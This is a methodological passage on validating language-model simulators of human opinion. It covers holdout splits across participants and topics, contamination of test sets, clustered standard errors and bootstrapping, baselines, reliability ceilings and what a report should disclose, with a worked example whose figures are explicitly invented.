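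Running a test on a commercial service gives the provider a copy of the cases and of any human answers in the prompts. If the provider keeps the prompts and trains on them, the test is contaminated for the next model. Before using a private test set, the custodian should get written terms that rule out storage and training, or run an open-weight model on her own computers. In either case, she should do the scoring on her own computers.

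### How a clean test set gets used up

A test set the model has never seen can still lose its value if the researcher uses the results to revise the simulator. Suppose her simulator does badly on the invented mole case. She reads the human ratings, decides that people dislike casual medical reassurance, and adds a sentence to the prompt saying so. The simulator's score on the mole case no longer shows how well it would do on a new case.

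Choosing between prompts by their test scores has the same effect, even if she never reads an individual answer. She has many prompts to choose from. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes how published simulations differ even in whether their prompts include any information about the person.

Suppose she tries 20 prompts, and each would be right 65% of the time on new cases. On a test of 200 independent cells, each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the errors were independent across prompts, the best of the 20 would score about 71% on average, purely by luck. In practice, all the prompts face the same cells, so their errors are correlated and the overstatement is smaller:

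overstatement ≈ m × standard error × √(1 − r)

Here m is how far the highest score tends to lie above the average, in standard errors (about 1.87 for 20 prompts), and r is the correlation between the prompts' errors. If r is 0.75, the overstatement is about 3 points. It would be about 1 point with 2,000 independent cells, but 2,000 ratings of the same 22 cases contain much less information.

Choosing between models has the same problem. On Pew's January survey, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 each came within 5 points of the human results on some questions that the other model missed. The choice of test questions can therefore affect which model looks better.

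The researcher should keep a separate development set, which she can use as often as she likes to choose the model, write the prompt and fix errors in the code. She then runs the finished simulator once on the final test set. The two sets should differ in the same way that the data used to build the simulator will differ from the data it handles in real use. To support a claim that the simulator works on new topics, for example, the final test needs topics that weren't in the development set.

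Bafna and colleagues compared seven models on development data from the 2024 survey and chose GPT-4.1, which had the highest correlation for average answers (0.76). On the 2026 questions it scored 0.71, or 0.62 with the predictions exactly as registered. Choosing the best of seven models could explain a drop of this size, but the new questions may also have been harder, and the estimates are too imprecise to tell. Either way, 0.76 was the wrong number to report as the simulator's accuracy on new questions.

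If the final score is disappointing, the researcher can change the prompt and try again, but the final test set then becomes part of the development set, and she needs new human judgments for the next test. She should report both scores, along with the number of prompts and models she tried.

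## A worked analysis from split to reported result

Suppose a company asks 300 users to judge 120 cases of its AI assistant's behavior as acceptable or unacceptable. The cases cover 12 topics, such as medical advice, politics and reporting crimes, with 10 cases on each. To keep the arithmetic simple, every user judges every case.

The company wants to know what users who didn't take part in the consultation would think about subjects it didn't cover, so the main claim concerns those users and subjects. Five cases on each topic come from an older public survey whose results were online before the model's training cutoff, so the model may have been trained on them. The researcher wrote the other five after the cutoff, so the model can't have been trained on those.

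### Dividing the table

After grouping near-copies, the researcher holds out 60 participants and 3 topics, chosen at random. She also holds out one published case and one fresh case from each of the other 9 topics.

| Block | Participants × cases | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Building data | 240 × 72 | 17,280 |
| New participants, known cases | 60 × 72 | 4,320 |
| Known participants, new cases on known topics | 240 × 18 | 4,320 |
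| Known participants, new topics | 240 × 30 | 7,200 |
| New participants, new cases on known topics | 60 × 18 | 1,080 |
| New participants, new topics | 60 × 30 | 1,800 |

The blocks total 36,000 cells, and fewer than half are used to build the simulator. The table has no test block for known participants on known cases because the company has no missing judgments to fill in.

The simulator is an open-weight language model fine-tuned on the building data. Its prompt gives a short demographic profile of each person and, for known participants, their other ratings from the building data.

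Some quick checks can expose a bad simulator before the researcher uses any test data. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions*, had models rate how harmful 160 claims would be to particular groups, answering as men, as women and from a neutral point of view. They checked whether the neutral rating fell between the other two, whether ratings stayed stable across minor model updates, and whether the ratings given as men and as women differed where earlier research suggested they should. No model passed every check. The models are now old, but the checks still work on new ones. Passing them isn't evidence of accuracy, so the researcher still registers her predictions and runs the test.

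### Why counting cells misleads

Suppose the simulator agrees with people on 70% of the 1,800 cells where both participant and topic are new. If the cells were independent, the standard error would be:

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,800) = 0.011, or 1.1 points

But each topic supplies 600 of those cells. If the simulator incorrectly predicts how people feel about assistants that report crimes, it will be wrong about many people and several cases at once. If agreement varies between topics with a standard deviation of 8 points, three topics give a standard error of 8 ÷ √3, or about 4.6 points, and recruiting more participants can't reduce it.

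The design effect expresses the same problem as a loss of sample size. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, gives the formula:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (cells per topic − 1)

Here ρ is the share of the variance in cell scores that lies between topics, about 0.03 in this example (0.08² ÷ 0.21). The design effect is about 19, so the 1,800 cells contain about as much information as 95 independent ones.

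Three topics give a poor estimate of how much topics vary, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 4.3 on the standard error instead of the usual 1.96. This widens the interval further, to 70% plus or minus 20 points, which includes the 50% expected from coin flips.

To test more topics, she builds the simulator four times, holding out a different three topics each time, until she has tested all 12. The standard error falls to 8 ÷ √12, or about 2.3 points, and the interval narrows to about plus or minus 5. Both figures are slightly too small because the four builds share much of their data. Twelve is also still a small number of topics. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the standard correction needs about 50 groups, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

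The argument that cases are a sample, like participants, goes back to a 1973 paper by Clark on language experiments. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes a memory researcher who averages each participant's score over a word list and then runs an ordinary t-test. The test treats the words as fixed, so it can't show whether the result would hold for other words. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, used simulations to show that such tests can give at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases.

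The same correction matters for language-model benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Grouping the questions by passage made the standard error three times as large.

### Resampling participants and topics

Participants add error too, because some people are harder to predict than others. If agreement varies between participants with a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance of the score is approximately:

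(topic variance ÷ topics) + (participant variance ÷ participants) + (remaining variance ÷ cells)

With 3 topics and 60 participants, the standard error is 4.9 points. Doubling the number of tested participants reduces it only to 4.8, while rotating through all 12 topics reduces it to 2.7.

She doesn't have to estimate each variance separately. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied a method that resamples the rows and columns of a table independently. Applied to the rotated test, it works like this:

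1. Draw 60 participants from the 60 tested, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Separately draw 12 topics from the 12, also with replacement, and keep all the cases on each.
3. Score the cells where the drawn participants and topics meet. If a participant came up twice and a topic three times, their cells count six times.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the scores.

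Resampling individual cells instead would bring back the misleadingly small standard error. Owen cites a proof that no bootstrap can be exactly right for crossed data, but shows that resampling rows and columns independently only slightly overstates the standard error when there are many of both. With three topics, it would understate the topic error, giving about 3.8 points instead of 4.6, and one draw in nine would contain the same topic three times.

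The main alternative is a mixed model, which estimates separate variances for participants and cases. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends it for this kind of data. If she also runs the simulator several times per cell, the runs add another source of variation. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the bootstrap to such designs by giving every participant, topic and run its own random weight and multiplying the weights together.

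To compare the simulator with a baseline, she should score both on the same cells in each resample and record the difference. Topics that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, so part of the error cancels. If each score has a standard error of 2.7 points and their errors correlate at 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.8 if the errors were uncorrelated.

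### Choosing the baselines and the ceiling

The baseline in each block should use the same human data as the simulator. For known cases, the researcher can fit a regression to the answers of the participants whose data were used to build the simulator, then predict each new person's answer from their profile. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) used fitted models this way in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* to find out how much people's profiles reveal about their attitudes to AI. The researcher can't fit a regression to a case without answers, so for new cases the baseline is the most common answer in the closest data available.

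To estimate the ceiling, she asks 100 participants to judge some of the cases again two weeks later, and 82% of their answers match. A perfect predictor can score higher than 82%, because it only has to match each person's usual answer. If everyone gives their usual answer to every case 90% of the time, 82% of answers will match (0.9² + 0.1²) and the ceiling is 90%. But 82% would also match if 64% of answers were completely firm and the other 36% were coin flips, and then the ceiling would be only 82%. Without more retests, she can say only that the ceiling is between 82% and 90%.

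These limits assume that nobody changed their mind between the two sittings. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses a ten-day retest for one survey but a two-year retest for the General Social Survey, which is long enough for opinions to change. Borrowing a reliability figure is riskier because it may not suit a new set of cases. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), for example, compares simulated respondents with a human reliability of 0.78 pooled from published studies.

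The ceiling for individual judgments is about the same in every block because it depends on the people, not the simulator. Community averages need a different ceiling. Suppose the true share of users who accept a case averages about 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 points across cases. With 60 people per case, even a perfect predictor's correlation with the measured shares would be about 0.98, and with 17 people, as in CoVal, it would be about 0.92. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) calculates a ceiling of 0.90 for differences between societies' average ratings.

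Some studies use a lower benchmark, the correlation between one typical rater and the average of the others. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* reports this figure alongside the ceiling for an ideal predictor. A simulator that reaches the lower benchmark predicts the group as well as one typical person does, but it may still be well below the ceiling.

### The results

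The scores below are averages over the four builds. All are invented. The plus-or-minus figures are 95% intervals from resampling participants and topics.

| Tested cells | All cases | Published cases | Fresh cases | Baseline on fresh cases | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known cases | 74% | 75% | 73% ± 4 | 72% (regression on profiles) | 82–90% |
| New participants, new cases on known topics | 72% | 74% | 70% ± 5 | 64% (topic's most common answer) | 82–90% |
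| New participants, new topics | 70% | 74% | 66% ± 7 | 55% (overall most common answer) | 82–90% |
| Known participants, new cases on known topics | 77% | 79% | 75% ± 4 | 73% (person's most common answer on the topic) | 82–90% |
| Known participants, new topics | 73% | 77% | 69% ± 6 | 62% (person's most common answer overall) | 82–90% |

The 66% score for new participants on fresh cases from new topics is the relevant result for the company's claim. The 70% score for all cases is too high to use as a forecast, because the company's future cases won't have published answers. The simulator beats the baseline by 11 points, and if the paired interval is plus or minus 6 points, that lead is unlikely to be due to luck.

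For new participants on known cases, the simulator's score is higher, but the simulator is nearly useless because it beats the regression by only one point and takes much more compute to run.

The researcher also runs the simulator without profiles, so it gives every new participant the same answer to a case. Suppose it scores 65% on the fresh cases from new topics. The profiles then add only one percentage point. Nearly all of the simulator's accuracy would come from guessing which side most people will take, so she shouldn't describe it as predicting individuals.

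The interval of plus or minus 7 applies to the average over many new topics. Because the standard deviation between topics is 8 points, agreement on a single new topic could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 85%. If the company needs a reliable answer on one topic, it can use a small human sample to correct the simulated average. However, Wei and Zhu (2026) found in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that adding predictions from conventional models helped only about as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents, and that language models helped less.

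Other uses need different measures. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues compared four language models on a 2024 survey of Europeans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individuals' answers with the lowest error, but other models sometimes came closer to the real spread of answers. Opinions on concrete uses of AI at work were particularly hard to reproduce, which suggests that judgments of specific AI behavior may also be hard to simulate.

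### Leaked answers or easier questions

For new participants, the score on fresh cases falls from 73% to 70% to 66% as the simulator loses first the answers to the case and then the whole topic. The score on published cases hardly changes, at 75%, 74% and 74%. The gap between published and fresh cases widens from 2 points to 8.

Leaked survey results would produce this pattern, because only a leak can directly supply the answer on a new topic. A leak adds little for a known case, since the data used to build the simulator already show the majority answer, whether or not the case was published. Using the old survey's results, the researcher also finds that predicting the published majority answer for everyone would score 74%, the same as the simulator.

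People might answer the published cases more consistently, and *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* found that models tend to do better on questions people answer consistently. But consistent answers should also help with known cases, where the gap is only 2 points.

A better rival explanation is that the published cases have more predictable majorities. Pollsters tend to ask about familiar issues, and a model may be able to predict from general training text which side most people take. This would matter a lot for new topics but little for known cases, where the building data already show which side is ahead.

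She can test this by asking people who haven't seen the results to guess the majority answer to each case. If they are right on 85% of published cases and 70% of fresh ones, predictability could explain much of the gap. Such comparisons are rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies in which only one compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions. She can also test an older model whose training cutoff came before the survey was published. If its gap widens by 4 points, predictable majorities probably explain most of the newer model's 6-point widening.

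Twelve topics may be too few for her to settle the question. If the widening varies between topics with a standard deviation of 9 points, its 95% interval runs from just above 0 to about 12 points, so the 2 points left over for leakage could easily be chance. The forecast for cases like the fresh ones is 66% under either explanation. For familiar issues that nobody has polled, the company could expect about 74% if majorities on familiar issues are easier to predict, but not if the simulator was relying on leaked results.

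### What to disclose

A report on this validation should include:

- **The claim**: which people, subjects and period it covers, and whether it concerns individuals, groups or the community average.
- **The split**: how many participants, cases and topics she held out, how she defined the topics, and how she grouped near-copies.
- **The simulator**: the exact model version, the full prompt, the data used for fine-tuning, what it knew about each person, and whether web search was on.
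- **Choices along the way**: how many models and prompts she tried, which data she used to choose between them, and what she changed after registering the predictions.
- **Dates**: the training cutoff, when people gave their answers, and when anyone first published answers to each case.
- **Scores**: a separate result for each block and topic, with its baseline, ceiling and interval, and a note of what she resampled.
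- **Exposure**: separate scores for published and fresh cases, and what her contamination checks could have missed.
- **Unusable replies**: how many there were and how she scored them.

A standard checklist won't cover all of this. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, presents 14 items that each received more than two-thirds of the votes from a panel of 80 experts. The items cover the model version, prompts and post-processing well, but none is about which participants, cases or topics were held out. Training-data leakage missed the voting threshold and is an optional item in the checklist's template, *GUIDE-LLM*, with boxes for yes, no and not applicable.

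### Questions to ask of a published score

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report more than most in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, which makes it a good example for practice. They gave four language models people's demographic profiles and had them predict those people's answers to 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. On the General Social Survey, the best model was right 58.9% of the time, the same as a lookup of how similar people answered, while a regression was right 62.2% of the time. On the World Values Survey, the best model scored 27.7% and the lookup 38.8%.

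The simulator and the baselines used different information. The lookup and the regression used real answers to the same questions from half the respondents, while the models had only profiles. The result is a good reason not to simulate a survey that has already taken place, but it can't show how the models would compare with a baseline on questions nobody has asked, where no such lookup exists.

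Chen and colleagues resampled people but not questions, so their intervals apply only to these 26 questions, and another set might give a different gap.

The reported accuracy depends on how unusable replies are counted. When the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to give a probability for each answer, 57% of its replies on the American survey were unusable. It was right on 51% of the usable replies, but its accuracy drops to 22% if the unusable ones count as wrong.

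Both surveys are public, so their totals may have leaked into the models' training data. Such a leak can't explain why the models did badly on individuals, but it could help explain why three of the four, when asked for probabilities, came very close to the overall distribution of answers on the American survey.

A simulator can exaggerate differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. A reader who saw only the overall distributions would miss this.

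*Would a trivial change to the prompt alter the conclusion?* Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the two Claude models' predictions on the American survey, while rerunning the same prompt changed 1% to 3%. Reversing the order also raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 58.7% to 60.6%, which put it above the lookup but still below the regression.
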